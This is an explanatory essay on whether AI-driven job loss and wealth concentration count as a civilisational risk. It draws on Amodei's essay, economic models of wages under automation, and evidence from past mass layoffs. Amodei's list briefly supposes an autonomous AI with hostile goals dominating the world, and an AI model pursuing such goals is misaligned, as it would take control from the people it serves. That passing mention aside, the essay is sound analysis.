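# Economic damage from advanced AI, and whether it belongs beside weapons and oppression as a civilisational risk

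## The claim that economic harm belongs beside weapons and oppression

Economic disruption from artificial intelligence (AI) means harm to people's livelihoods, or to the distribution of wealth, from AI systems that people use lawfully and that work as intended. Most writing on catastrophic AI risk focuses instead on dangers that involve misuse or malfunction, such as systems that escape human control, engineered plagues and dictatorships that nobody can overthrow. Governments have mostly treated automation as a matter for labour and tax policy, but some lists of the gravest dangers from AI include mass unemployment and extreme concentration of wealth.

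The best-known of these lists is in Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He writes about what he calls powerful AI: systems more capable than top human experts in most fields, able to work autonomously and to run in millions of copies. To convey what that would mean, he imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that appears around 2027. It has 50 million inhabitants, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate, and it takes ten cognitive actions for every one that people take. He then asks what a national security adviser should worry about, and gives five answers:

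1. Autonomy risks. The country may have hostile goals, and it may be able to dominate the world through weapons, hacking, influence or manufacturing.
2. Misuse for destruction. The country follows instructions, like a nation of mercenaries, and terrorists use some of its people to do far more damage than they could do alone.
3. Misuse for seizing power. A dictator or a rogue company built the country, controls it and uses it to dominate everyone else.
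4. Economic disruption. The country threatens nobody and still does severe harm.
5. Indirect effects. The country's inventions change the world so quickly that some of the changes destabilise it.

In the fourth item, Amodei supposes that the country poses none of the first three security threats and "simply participates peacefully in the global economy". Amodei then asks whether it could "still create severe risks" merely by being so advanced and effective that it disrupts that economy, "causing mass unemployment or radically concentrating wealth". In this case the country does exactly what its customers pay for, so a safeguard designed to catch disobedient systems or malicious users would not be triggered.

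Amodei worries about two kinds of economic harm. One is job displacement, where AI takes over work faster than people can find other work. The other is what he calls economic concentration of power, where a few people hold so much wealth that they in effect control government policy, while everyone else has lost the bargaining power that came from being needed. Either could happen without the other. A country might keep nearly everyone in work while a few wealthy owners controlled its policy, or it might lose most of its jobs but share the gains from AI widely.

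### How much weight Amodei gives it

Press coverage made the items on the list look like equals. Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* that Amodei was warning of "civilization-level damage", and listed "massive job loss" first among his specific warnings, before terrorism and authoritarian rule.

Amodei's own text supports a weaker claim. He groups the first three dangers together as security risks, and he turns to economics only after asking the reader to set those aside or assume that someone has solved them. This may only be a way of discussing one danger at a time, since he also supposes the autonomy problem solved before he discusses terrorism. The order of his list isn't a ranking. Seizure of power comes third, yet he says it probably deserves substantially more worry than destruction by individuals and small groups, which comes second. He doesn't make a similar comparison for economic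 disruption.

He gives cyberattacks much less space than biological weapons, partly because they are much less likely to kill people. If likely deaths were the only standard, economic disruption would get even less. Instead it gets a full section, in which he warns of a short-term shock to labour markets "unprecedented in size" and a concentration of wealth "that will break society". He therefore seems to be using a second standard, something like damage to the way a society works, though he never states it or says how to weigh it against lives.

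Near the end, he writes that job loss and concentrated wealth are "grave problems in their own right", but that they may also force people to confront the other dangers amid public anger and perhaps civil unrest. On that view, unemployment is worrying partly because it could make a country less able to deal with plagues and autocrats.

Of his two economic worries, concentrated wealth is also closer to the security risks. He introduces it as another kind of disempowerment, alongside disempowerment by AI systems and by governments that use force. That makes it similar to his third item, except that the power comes from money rather than drones and surveillance. Job displacement does not closely resemble any of the security risks on his list.

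Amodei claims that economic disruption is severe enough to appear in an account of dangers to civilisation. He doesn't claim that it is as bad as a global dictatorship or that it deserves the same effort. Those are stronger claims and need their own arguments.

### The fear of machines before AI

The worry is about as old as industrial machinery. Maneschi, writing on the classical economists, says that the public in early nineteenth-century England marvelled at machines, but much of the working class saw them as a threat to its livelihood. The Luddites broke machines, and workers who had lost their jobs rioted.

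David Ricardo, the leading English economist of the time, had believed that labour-saving machines benefited every class, but he withdrew that opinion in a chapter he added to *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. In his example, a capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays workers for the year. The workers produce goods worth £15,000, so he recovers his £13,000 and makes £2,000 profit. The next year, half of them build a machine worth £7,500 and the other half produce £7,500 of food and necessaries. His capital and profit are unchanged, but after he takes his £2,000 profit out of the food and necessaries, only £5,500 remains to employ workers the following year, less than half of the original £13,000.

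Ricardo concluded that the workers' fear of machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error". He still thought governments should not discourage machines, because capital would then move abroad and take all of the jobs with it, whereas a machine at home needed some people to build and run it. Cheaper goods would also help owners save more and, in time, use those savings to hire workers again. He had imagined a sudden invention to make the principle clear, but he noted that real discoveries were gradual, a qualification that matters for the later debate.

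A century later, early in the Great Depression, Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, told readers that they would soon hear a great deal about a "new disease", technological unemployment. He defined it as unemployment caused by ways of saving labour "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". He expected the new uses to catch up, and called the problem "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that the change would come "gradually, not as a catastrophe", and that within a hundred years people in progressive countries would live four to eight times as well as in 1930. Their hard problem would be how to fill their leisure, and he suggested three-hour shifts to spread the remaining work around.

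But the fear kept returning. According to an article on OODA Loop, a news and analysis site, a president of the Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen, an American union, asked whether automation would bring "increasing unemployment rather than economic security". In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief thought that human labour could go the way of horses in farming, whose role tractors had first reduced and then ended. Ricardo had also used horses, but in his example they replace workers. A farmer feeds horses with the food that used to feed fifty men, and the men become redundant.

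Ricardo and Keynes both expected the adjustment to work, provided change was gradual. Amodei accepts that people recovered from every earlier shock, but he expects this time to be different because AI covers a much wider range of human abilities and is arriving much faster. He therefore disputes the classical assumption about pace more than the reasoning built on it.

### The Senate hearing of May 2023

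An exchange in the United States Senate shows how easily the economic danger of AI can be confused with the danger to human survival. On 16 May 2023, a subcommittee under Senator Richard Blumenthal questioned Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). Blumenthal described the displacement of millions of workers as perhaps "the biggest nightmare". He then read out an old sentence in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Blumenthal suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", and asked whether Altman shared that concern.

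Asked about jobs, Altman said he expected a significant impact that was hard to predict, and better jobs afterwards. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist on the same panel, was less sure. He said that new professions had always appeared in the past, but he expected this time to be different and thought nobody knew over what time scale. He also pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, and said he didn't believe Altman's worst fear was employment. When Blumenthal invited a reply, Altman did not mention extinction but said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways.

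People who followed AI risk mocked Senator Blumenthal on Twitter for taking Altman's statement about human survival to be about jobs. Two years later, Jess Whittlestone wrote in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* that they had done so "quite reasonably", since Altman had meant AI killing everyone, but that she had begun to wonder whether the two threats were so far apart. She argued, as Blumenthal had not, that if AI did almost all work, people might have very little control over the resources they need to survive. This would require AI that beats people at most cognitive tasks, automation of most valuable work, and a human failure to keep high-level control of the AI systems in the economy. She called these assumptions debatable but not unreasonable.

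### Terms for the economics

In the same testimony, Altman said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was good at "tasks, not jobs". Economists draw the same distinction. A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can do, and a job is a bundle of tasks. A paralegal's job might include searching case law, drafting letters, filing documents and calming a client. Software could take over the first two without eliminating the job, although an employer might then need fewer paralegals.

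Displacement occurs when machines take over tasks that people used to do. Reinstatement occurs when new tasks emerge in which people have the advantage, which restores demand for their labour. Christina Montgomery of IBM gave the senators her own job as an example of reinstatement. It had not existed when she joined the company, and she led a team of AI governance specialists whose roles were only about three years old. In these terms, Keynes's technological unemployment occurs when displacement outpaces reinstatement.

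The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work, rather than to profits, rent and interest. In Ricardo's example, workers receive £13,000 of the £15,000 produced before the machine is introduced, or 87 per cent, and £5,500 of £7,500 afterwards, or 73 per cent. Output also falls in his example, but the labour share can fall even when output grows. If output had doubled to £30,000 while wages stayed at £13,000, the labour share would have halved to 43 per cent without anyone's pay falling.

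Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms and households after its invention. Amodei allows time for firms to adopt AI, so his forecast for jobs extends further than his forecast for the technology itself. Axios quoted him as expecting AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years, while also thinking that AI more capable than everyone might exist in only one or two.

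### Terms for the size of a disaster

Much of the vocabulary used by writers on extreme risk goes back to Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). *Global Catastrophic Risks* uses "global catastrophic risk" loosely, for a risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. Its candidates include pandemics, nuclear accidents, "worldwide tyrannies" and "economic collapse", so the term could cover economic harm from the start.

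They also give a rough threshold. A disaster that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars counts, even if some region escapes, while one that kills 10,000 people or costs 10 billion dollars does not. They leave the range in between vague. Either kind of loss is enough, so a disaster that kills no one can qualify on economic damage alone.

Whether AI disruption would qualify depends on whether the winners' gains are subtracted from the losers' losses, which the threshold does not specify. Bostrom and Cirkovic give an influenza pandemic as their example of a 10-trillion-dollar loss, and a pandemic makes the world poorer. In Amodei's scenario the world gets richer, with growth of perhaps 10 to 20 per cent a year, while many people lose their incomes. Their losses alone could reach 10 trillion dollars, but subtracting the winners' gains would leave no net loss.

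To compare risks more finely, Bostrom and Cirkovic rate each one by its scope (how many people it affects), its intensity (how badly it affects them) and its probability. Intensity runs from imperceptible through endurable to terminal, and "terminal" covers a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life as well as death. They rate a recession in one country as local in scope and endurable in intensity. Mass unemployment across the world would be global in scope, and their scheme would count it as a global catastrophe even if its intensity stayed endurable.

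An existential risk is a narrower category, limited to threats of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could otherwise have become. Bostrom and Cirkovic single it out because nobody recovers from such an event, so there is no chance to learn from the first one. Philosophers still dispute the details, and Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, examines whether to define the loss in terms of potential or of expected value. Permanence is the hardest condition for economic harm to meet, because a generation of unemployment, however miserable, could end. Concentrated wealth comes closer if it leads to lock-in, where people can no longer change the conditions they live under.

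"Civilisational risk" is the loosest of these terms and the closest to Amodei's usage, though he does not define it. It could mean a danger that might do severe and lasting damage to how human society as a whole functions, whether or not it kills most people. Economic disruption can meet that definition even while output rises, but only if the damage outlasts the transition.

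## How automation can lower wages while output grows

Economic damage can outlast the transition only if people's work stays poorly paid or unwanted after the economy has had time to adjust. Most economists expect pay and demand for work to recover. According to *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025), they think automation usually creates at least as many opportunities as it destroys. Two centuries of rising average wages support this view, but throughout that time there was a lot of work that machines couldn't do. Economic models can show how much the view depends on such work existing.

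### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Many of these models build on the work of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who treat production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, a 2026 essay by Gans, summarises the 2019 version of their model. Displacement of workers by machines lowers the demand for labour, higher productivity raises it because cheaper goods attract more buyers, and reinstatement restores it through new tasks for people. Wages rise or fall depending on which effects are larger.

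Suppose an accounting firm employs 100 clerks to process invoices, and software takes over half of each clerk's work. If nothing else changed, the firm would need 50 clerks. But an invoice now costs less to process, so the firm cuts its price, and if orders rise by 40 per cent it needs 70. If it also starts selling a fraud check that only people can do, which takes another 20 clerks, it employs 90. Workers do worst when the software is barely cheaper than they are, because it displaces just as many of them but the price hardly falls and orders hardly rise.

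Reinstatement has had a large effect in the past. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that this will continue. Korinek and Suh use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can perform every task people can. They divide work into much smaller tasks than a job description does, and at that level they see new jobs as new combinations of old tasks. Prompt engineering is a new job, but it consists of defining a goal, writing an instruction, reading the result and deciding whether to try again, all of which people did before. A machine that can already do the component tasks could do a new job as soon as someone invents it.

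Pay and employment can also move in opposite directions. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that AI will change the value of expertise as well as the number of jobs. Gans illustrates their framework with an accounting clerk. If software takes over the routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is harder and fewer people qualify for it, so pay may rise while employment falls. In another occupation, software might take over the hardest part, so more people could do the rest and employment might rise while pay fell.

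### The farming example

Amodei uses agriculture to show how labour markets normally respond to machines. Better ploughs made farmers faster at parts of their job and raised their wages. Threshing machines and seed drills then took over whole tasks, but the farmer's remaining work became more productive still. When machines do 90 per cent of a job, people can do ten times as much of the remaining 10 per cent, so output rises tenfold. Eventually combine harvesters and tractors did almost everything, and farm employment fell steeply. The share of Americans living on farms has fallen from about 90 per cent 250 years ago to the low single digits now.

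If machines take over 90 per cent of the human work on a field, a farmer can handle ten fields in the time one used to take. At 99 per cent, the farmer can handle a hundred, and at 99.9 per cent, a thousand. At 100 per cent, nobody needs the farmer. Output per worker grows fastest just before the job disappears, so a boom in productivity and pay is poor evidence that a job is safe.

Employment in the middle stage also depends on how much more people buy. If machines cut the human work per field to a tenth, output has to grow tenfold to keep everyone employed. If people only want twice as much food, farms need a fifth of the workers. Gans makes the same point about lawyers. Cheaper legal work may attract many new clients, or the same clients may need fewer lawyers.

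Some critics accused Amodei of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the assumption that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so that every task a machine takes over is lost to people for good. He agrees that the amount isn't fixed. Farmers' descendants went to work in factories and later in offices, and wages rose with output. But he doubts that people will do the new work if machines can do it too. His argument doesn't depend on the fallacy, though it does require machines that are good at nearly everything.

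The farming example also helps explain what looked like changes of mind by Amodei in 2026. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that he was moving from talking about jobs disappearing to talking about them changing and multiplying. He had cited the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency can increase demand, and Amdahl's law, under which the slowest part of a system limits its speed. In June, according to a later article in Fortune (2026), he argued that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". The May remarks fit the middle stage of the farming example, and the June remark fits the last stage.

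### A ceiling on wages

Once a machine can do a task, the machine's price limits what an employer will pay a person to do it. If a worker writes 10 product descriptions an hour and a machine writes them for $2 each, an employer has no reason to pay the worker more than $20 an hour. If the machine's price falls to 5 cents each, that limit falls to 50 cents an hour, even though the worker is as productive as before and the economy probably produces more product descriptions than ever.

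The price could fall quickly. A September 2026 report summarised on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page found that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, the machine's price would fall from $2 to 15 cents after one year and about 1 cent after two, and the ceiling would fall from $20 to $1.54 and then 12 cents. But Epoch AI measured performance on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Paid work also involves checking and correcting the results and fitting them into a business, and those costs may fall much more slowly.

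The ceiling applies to the wage in money, but the worker's standard of living depends on what that wage buys. At 5 cents each, 50 cents buys ten product descriptions, as $20 did when they cost $2. If all prices fell in the same proportion as the wage, the worker would lose nothing. The loss comes from things that machines have not made cheaper, such as rent on scarce land.

Workers can also escape the ceiling by moving to tasks that machines can't do, which may pay better than before. If a hospital can read a thousand scans an hour, it has more use for a doctor who can decide what to do about them. Gans and Avi Goldfarb add that the doctor may also get better at the remaining work. A radiologist who no longer does routine triage can give more attention to difficult diagnoses, which is very valuable when one weak step can spoil the whole result.

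### How many tasks are left for people

In Korinek and Suh's model, tasks differ in complexity, and machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so plenty of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. At first, automation lets an economy use its machines on more tasks, which makes scarce human labour more valuable. Later, workers crowd into the few tasks machines still can't do, and labour stops being scarce.

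Suppose an economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labour and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, so tasks are fairly poor substitutes for one another. If *a* is the share of tasks that machines can do, their formulas give output per unit of labour as 1 / (*a*²/10 + (1 − *a*)²) and the wage as [output × (1 − *a*)]². The formulas hold until *a* reaches 10/11, after which making more tasks automatable changes neither output nor the wage.

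| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages peak when about 70 per cent of tasks are automated and then fall, while output keeps growing until about 90 per cent are automated. With stronger complementarity, wages drop more suddenly. In one of Korinek and Suh's own examples, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, and soon afterwards wages fall by about 85 per cent.

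This is with a fixed stock of machines. In practice automation makes capital more profitable, so people build more of it, and labour may become scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. If some tasks always remain for people, the result depends on speed. With the values they use in their simulations, faster automation means faster wage growth as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks by no more than 9 per cent a year. Between 9 and 18 per cent, wages still grow, but further speed slows them down. Above 18 per cent they collapse. (The exact percentages depend on assumptions about saving and technology, so I would not read them as forecasts; their business-as-usual scenario has 1 per cent.)

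If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years and within five. In the slower case, wages grow a little and then collapse before machines can do everything, while output growth settles at 18 per cent a year. In the faster case, wages collapse after about three years. They also simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of difficult tasks for people. Wages collapse there too, but start to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated. Korinek writes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that wages may decline if automation goes too quickly, "even if full automation is never reached".

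So the long-run result depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. Human brains are finite, so it is hard to see how the tasks people are able to do could be unlimited in complexity. An endless supply of human-only tasks would more likely come from law or preference, as with the priests, judges and lawmakers that Korinek and Suh mention. But a limit that machines take a century to reach would make little difference to anyone working now.

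### Wages tied to the cost of computing

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines where wages end up if AGI arrives and computing power grows without bound. Restrepo co-wrote the task model and has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. He separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Energy, food and logistics are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary.

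In his model, machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work. If one essential task still required people, it would limit output in the rest of the economy, and its price would rise until automating it was worthwhile. After that, people's work is worth the computing power it saves. If replicating an hour of someone's work would use computing power that could otherwise produce $30 of output, an employer will pay that person up to $30. People may remain the only ones doing some supplementary work, but only because they do it for less than machines would cost.

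Wages therefore stop growing with the economy, and the labour share falls towards zero as computing power expands. That limit is a long way off on Restrepo's figures. He cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and about 10²¹ for all the world's computers, which would make those computers equal to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. But the brain comparison is a poor guide to dates, because AI doesn't have to copy a brain to do the same work. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models.

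Restrepo also proves that total wages end up higher than before AGI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things in the old way, they would earn at least their old wages, so the wider economy must be paying them at least as much. Restrepo assumes that computing power and labour are the only scarce resources, and that the economy starts with no computing power.

That starting point matters because today's workers already earn more thanks to machines that other people own. Korinek and Suh's simulations start with machines doing 61 per cent of tasks. After the collapse, wages are no lower than they would be in an economy without automation, as in Restrepo's proof, but by Korinek and Suh's formulas they are only a little over a third of their starting level. The two results are compatible, but Restrepo's proof does not show that wages will stay at or above today's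 level.

### Wages below subsistence

Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in January 2025, guessed that there was about a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence (the minimum a person needs to stay alive) within 20 years, and two in three within 100.

For this to happen, something that people need has to stay scarce while AI workers multiply. Land, minerals and energy are the obvious candidates. Restrepo concedes that his zone without AGI would have to compete with the rest of the economy for such resources, although he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Korinek and Suh are more pessimistic. When they add a resource in fixed supply that earns a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even in the business-as-usual scenario, where humans never run out of tasks.

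Low wages need not mean poverty. Barnett says he isn't predicting starvation, because people could live on dividends, government support or charity. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people vastly better off even as their wages collapse. They published the essay through Mechanize, a company with a stake in automation. Their conclusion depends on who receives the income that no longer goes to workers.

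### Why AI may differ from earlier machines

Amodei gives four reasons to expect a harder adjustment than in farming, one of which is speed. He writes that in two years AI models went from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers. He grants that speed by itself only makes the transition more painful. Korinek and Suh's model suggests that speed can do somewhat more damage, because automation that persistently outpaces investment can keep wages down even when human tasks remain.

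Harm to workers is more likely to last if AI affects many kinds of work at once, and Amodei calls AI "a general labor substitute for humans". Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law need similar general abilities, so a graduate shut out of one field could move to another if AI affected only one of them. If AI affects all three, along with the new jobs that would normally appear, then reinstatement, the creation of new work for people, no longer offsets the jobs lost.

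He also thinks that AI is overtaking people in general ability, starting with the least able. A displaced typist can learn another trade, but retraining won't help people whom AI has overtaken in this way, and he worries that they could become an unemployed or very badly paid underclass. Korinek and Suh find a similar pattern when workers in their model differ in skill, with a shrinking group of superstars earning more and more while automation devalues most other workers' labour.

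His last reason concerns bottlenecks. If a machine makes widgets but a person has to load it, and loading takes 1 per cent of the effort that making widgets used to take, workers can load enough material for a hundred times as many widgets. Such gaps in what machines can do have protected jobs before, but AI companies look for the gaps in their models and train the next version to close them. Early image generators, for example, drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many people mistook this for a permanent weakness. Some gaps may be harder to close than this one, such as the need for someone to take legal responsibility for a diagnosis.

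### Slow adoption

Companies may take years to use what AI can do, but Amodei's forecast for jobs already allows for this. He argues that the delay will "merely buy us time", and that start-ups will either help older firms adopt AI or replace them.

Slowing automation may help workers more than he allows. If some tasks always remain for people, slower automation can turn a collapse in wages into steady growth, because capital has time to keep up. If machines can eventually do everything, delay only postpones the collapse. Korinek and Suh find that workers could still gain significantly from the delay, but a growing share of output would be lost.

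Restrepo finds that the effect on wages also depends on what delays automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If chips are plentiful but the algorithms aren't good enough yet, firms automate each task as soon as they can, and workers with the affected skills may suddenly lose income.

### Physical work

Office workers who lose their jobs to AI might move into physical work such as construction, cooking and care. Amodei replies that machines already do much physical work, that powerful AI would speed up robotics, and that losing only the office jobs would still be an unprecedented shock. If millions of office workers did seek physical work, they would also compete with the people already doing it, and wages there could fall long before robots took those jobs.

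*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) argues formally that physical work can keep labour's share of income above zero indefinitely. It draws on Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy, like walking across a cluttered room, can take machines far more computation than things people find hard, like arithmetic. Bara presents his change to Restrepo's model as allowing mental and physical tasks to require different amounts of computation, but Restrepo's model already allowed this for every task. Bara's result differs because he assumes either that machines can never do some essential physical task, however much computing power they have, or that computing power stops growing.

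His numerical example makes neither assumption, and the labour share falls to zero. Replicating an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replicating an hour of mental work, and computing power grows by 22 per cent a year. Machines take over the mental work after about 11.5 years, which halves the labour share, and the physical work after about 92 years. If computing power doubled every year, they would take over the physical work after about 27 years. The example has only about half a million full-time workers, and a larger workforce would take longer to replace, so these dates are not very reliable. Still, they suggest that physical work could protect wages for a generation or more, but not permanently.

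### Work that people want from people

Some people may prefer a human therapist, waiter or judge even when a machine does the job as well. Amodei is less certain about this objection than about the others, but he doubts that such preferences could provide work for nearly everyone. He points out that AI already handles customer service, and that his sister found Claude's bedside manner better than her doctors' during a difficult pregnancy.

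Restrepo asks whether a patient would insist on a human therapist if the alternative were a system with the skills of the world's best therapists, available at any hour. If such a system were too expensive to use, people would keep the work, but its cost would still cap their pay.

The cap on wages disappears if customers refuse the machine at any price, or if the law forbids its use. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for people "nostalgic jobs", and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even after machines can technically do everything. I find it hard to guess how many would be enough.

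Priests and judges alone would not provide enough jobs, and care, teaching and live performance would probably have to account for most of them.

### Comparative advantage

The last objection is that people and AI should both be able to gain from trade, for the same reason that countries can. Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain even if one is better at producing everything, because each can specialise in what it gives up least to make.

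Suppose an AI system with a robot body costs $50 an hour to run, and in that hour it can write 1,000 reports or give 100 haircuts. A person can write one report or give one haircut in an hour. The AI gives up ten reports for each haircut, while the person gives up only one, so the person should cut hair. The AI's reports cost 5 cents each and its haircuts 50 cents, so the person can earn at most 50 cents an hour cutting hair, or 5 cents writing reports.

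Comparative advantage has made the person ten times better off, in line with the theory, but the wage is 50 cents an hour, or $4 for an eight-hour day. The person cannot live on that if food and rent cost $20 a day because land and energy are scarce and the AI economy uses them too.

The person cannot bargain for more, either. Restrepo notes that when one trading partner is large enough, it produces both goods and its costs set their relative price. Amodei argues that small frictions leave the person worse off. If booking and supervising a human barber costs 10 cents a haircut, the wage drops to 40 cents, and if it costs 50 cents, nobody hires the barber.

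Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* discusses the hopeful argument that people might still trade usefully with AI, even if it is as far beyond them as they are beyond ants. An hour the AI spends on one task is an hour it can't spend on another, so people could still sell their labor. Their wage would depend on how scarce the AI's time is, and each new batch of chips makes that time less scarce.

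The countries in Ricardo's model could also refuse to trade and live off their own farms, so trade could only improve on that. A worker who owns no land or machinery has no such fallback, and has to buy food and shelter at prices that depend on what the rest of the economy is willing to pay.

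## What sudden job loss has done to earnings, health and politics

Even if wages and employment eventually recover, an adjustment that takes 20 years lasts half of a working life. Its speed determines how many people have to start again in mid-career. Suppose a million people work in an occupation and each stays for 40 years, so that about 25,000 retire each year. If employers need 20,000 fewer people each year, they can hire fewer beginners without laying anyone off. If they need 100,000 fewer, they have to lay off 75,000 even if they hire no beginners.

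Those 75,000 people have skills that fit one occupation, and often one firm. Their homes are near the old workplace and may lose value if a large local employer closes. They took on debts based on their old pay. A household that earns $80,000 and pays $24,000 a year on its mortgage and other loans has $56,000 left. If its earnings fall by a quarter, that drops to $36,000, and it has to cut everything else by 36 per cent.

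### Earnings after a mass layoff

The standard evidence on lost earnings comes from *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), which used state records of quarterly earnings for 5 per cent of Pennsylvania's workers. It compared workers who kept the same job throughout with people who had spent at least six years with one employer and left between 1980 and 1986, when the firm had shrunk by 30 per cent or more. Most departures from a firm that has shrunk that much are layoffs.

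Workers who left at the end of 1981 had earned $21,868 a year in the late 1970s (in 1987 dollars), $2,804 less than the stable group. In 1986 they earned $19,759, which was $8,008 less than the stable group. The gap had grown by $5,203, nearly a quarter of their old pay. About $2,100 of that was a fall in their own pay, and the rest was growth they missed while the stable group's pay rose.

Across the whole sample, the average earnings loss five years after the layoff was about 25 per cent. Even people who found work in the same industry lost a lot, so general knowledge of the trade did not protect them. The true average may be larger, because Jacobson and colleagues left out the quarter of leavers who never earned anything in Pennsylvania again. Some had moved away, but others were probably unemployed.

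These were unusual workers in a bad recession, and people with that much seniority made up only 18 per cent of American layoffs at the time. But later studies in other places also find lasting losses. In Washington state, workers who lost their jobs in the 2008 recession were earning 16 per cent less five years later. In Europe, the five-year loss ranges from about 10 per cent in Scandinavia to about 30 per cent in Italy, Spain and Portugal.

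The loss also depends on how many other people are looking for work. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used national Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to add up men's losses over 20 years. A man who lost his job in a mass layoff lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of his old earnings if unemployment was below 6 per cent, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 per cent. For someone who had earned $50,000 a year, those losses would be $70,000 and $140,000. So if AI caused ten times as many layoffs, the total harm could be more than ten times as great.

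Gradual decline seems to cost workers much less. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) followed Swedish workers whose occupations shrank between 1986 and 2013. On average they lost no more than 2 to 5 per cent of their total earnings over the period. This average includes many people who never lost a job, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures for layoffs. But the difference partly reflects an advantage of slow decline, which gives people time to retire, retrain or move before employers dismiss them.

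New technology did not cause most of these layoffs, but it can increase the earnings that workers lose after a layoff. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used online job advertisements to measure how quickly the skills employers wanted were changing in each occupation. They attribute 45 per cent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. A bookkeeper who loses her job may find that every new bookkeeping job requires software she has never used, and take work in a shop instead. A shock from AI would presumably change job requirements and cause layoffs at the same time.

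### Towns and workers after the China shock

Economists used to expect that if a town lost its factories, people would move to where the jobs were, which would spread the damage thinly. The growth of Chinese exports after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 severely tested this idea. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed American workers from 2000 to 2019 and compared areas whose industries faced more or less Chinese competition.

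A simple comparison could mislead, since imports might rise because an industry's American firms are failing for other reasons. Autor and colleagues therefore predicted each area's exposure from China's exports to eight other rich countries, which should reflect China's growing strength rather than American problems.

For each standard deviation of extra exposure, an area lost about one in seven of its manufacturing jobs by 2019. Employers outside manufacturing replaced only about 60 per cent of the lost jobs in the first decade. After 2010 they hired quickly, mostly in health care, schools, shops and restaurants, and by 2019 the more exposed areas had gained more jobs overall than the less exposed ones.

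The number of jobs had fully recovered, but the population had grown too, so the share of working-age adults with a job was still about one percentage point lower than it would otherwise have been. The new jobs went largely to young people who had been children in 2000 and to immigrants taking their first American job. Former factory workers were almost as likely to have a job as similar workers elsewhere, but fewer of them moved up into well-paid work, and many ended up in lower-paying industries.

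They were also less likely than factory workers elsewhere to take a job in another area, the opposite of what the theory predicted. Autor and colleagues do not claim to know why, but suggest that falling house prices made it cheaper to stay. Low prices can also keep homeowners from moving, since the money from selling a house in a declining town may not buy one where the jobs are.

The design compares areas with one another, so it can't measure effects that Chinese imports had on all of them, such as lower shop prices. It shows that exposed places and workers fell behind, but not whether the country as a whole was worse off.

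### Engels' pause

Wages can also lag behind output across a whole country for a generation. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per British worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. He calls this Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. Between 1840 and 1900 wages grew faster than output per worker, by 123 per cent against 90 per cent.

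The optimists were right about the long run, but someone who started work in 1790 would have been old or dead before wages caught up. Allen's explanation is that new machines made capital scarce and profitable, profits took a larger share of income, and wages recovered only after owners had spent decades investing those profits. This resembles Korinek and Suh's race between automation and capital accumulation.

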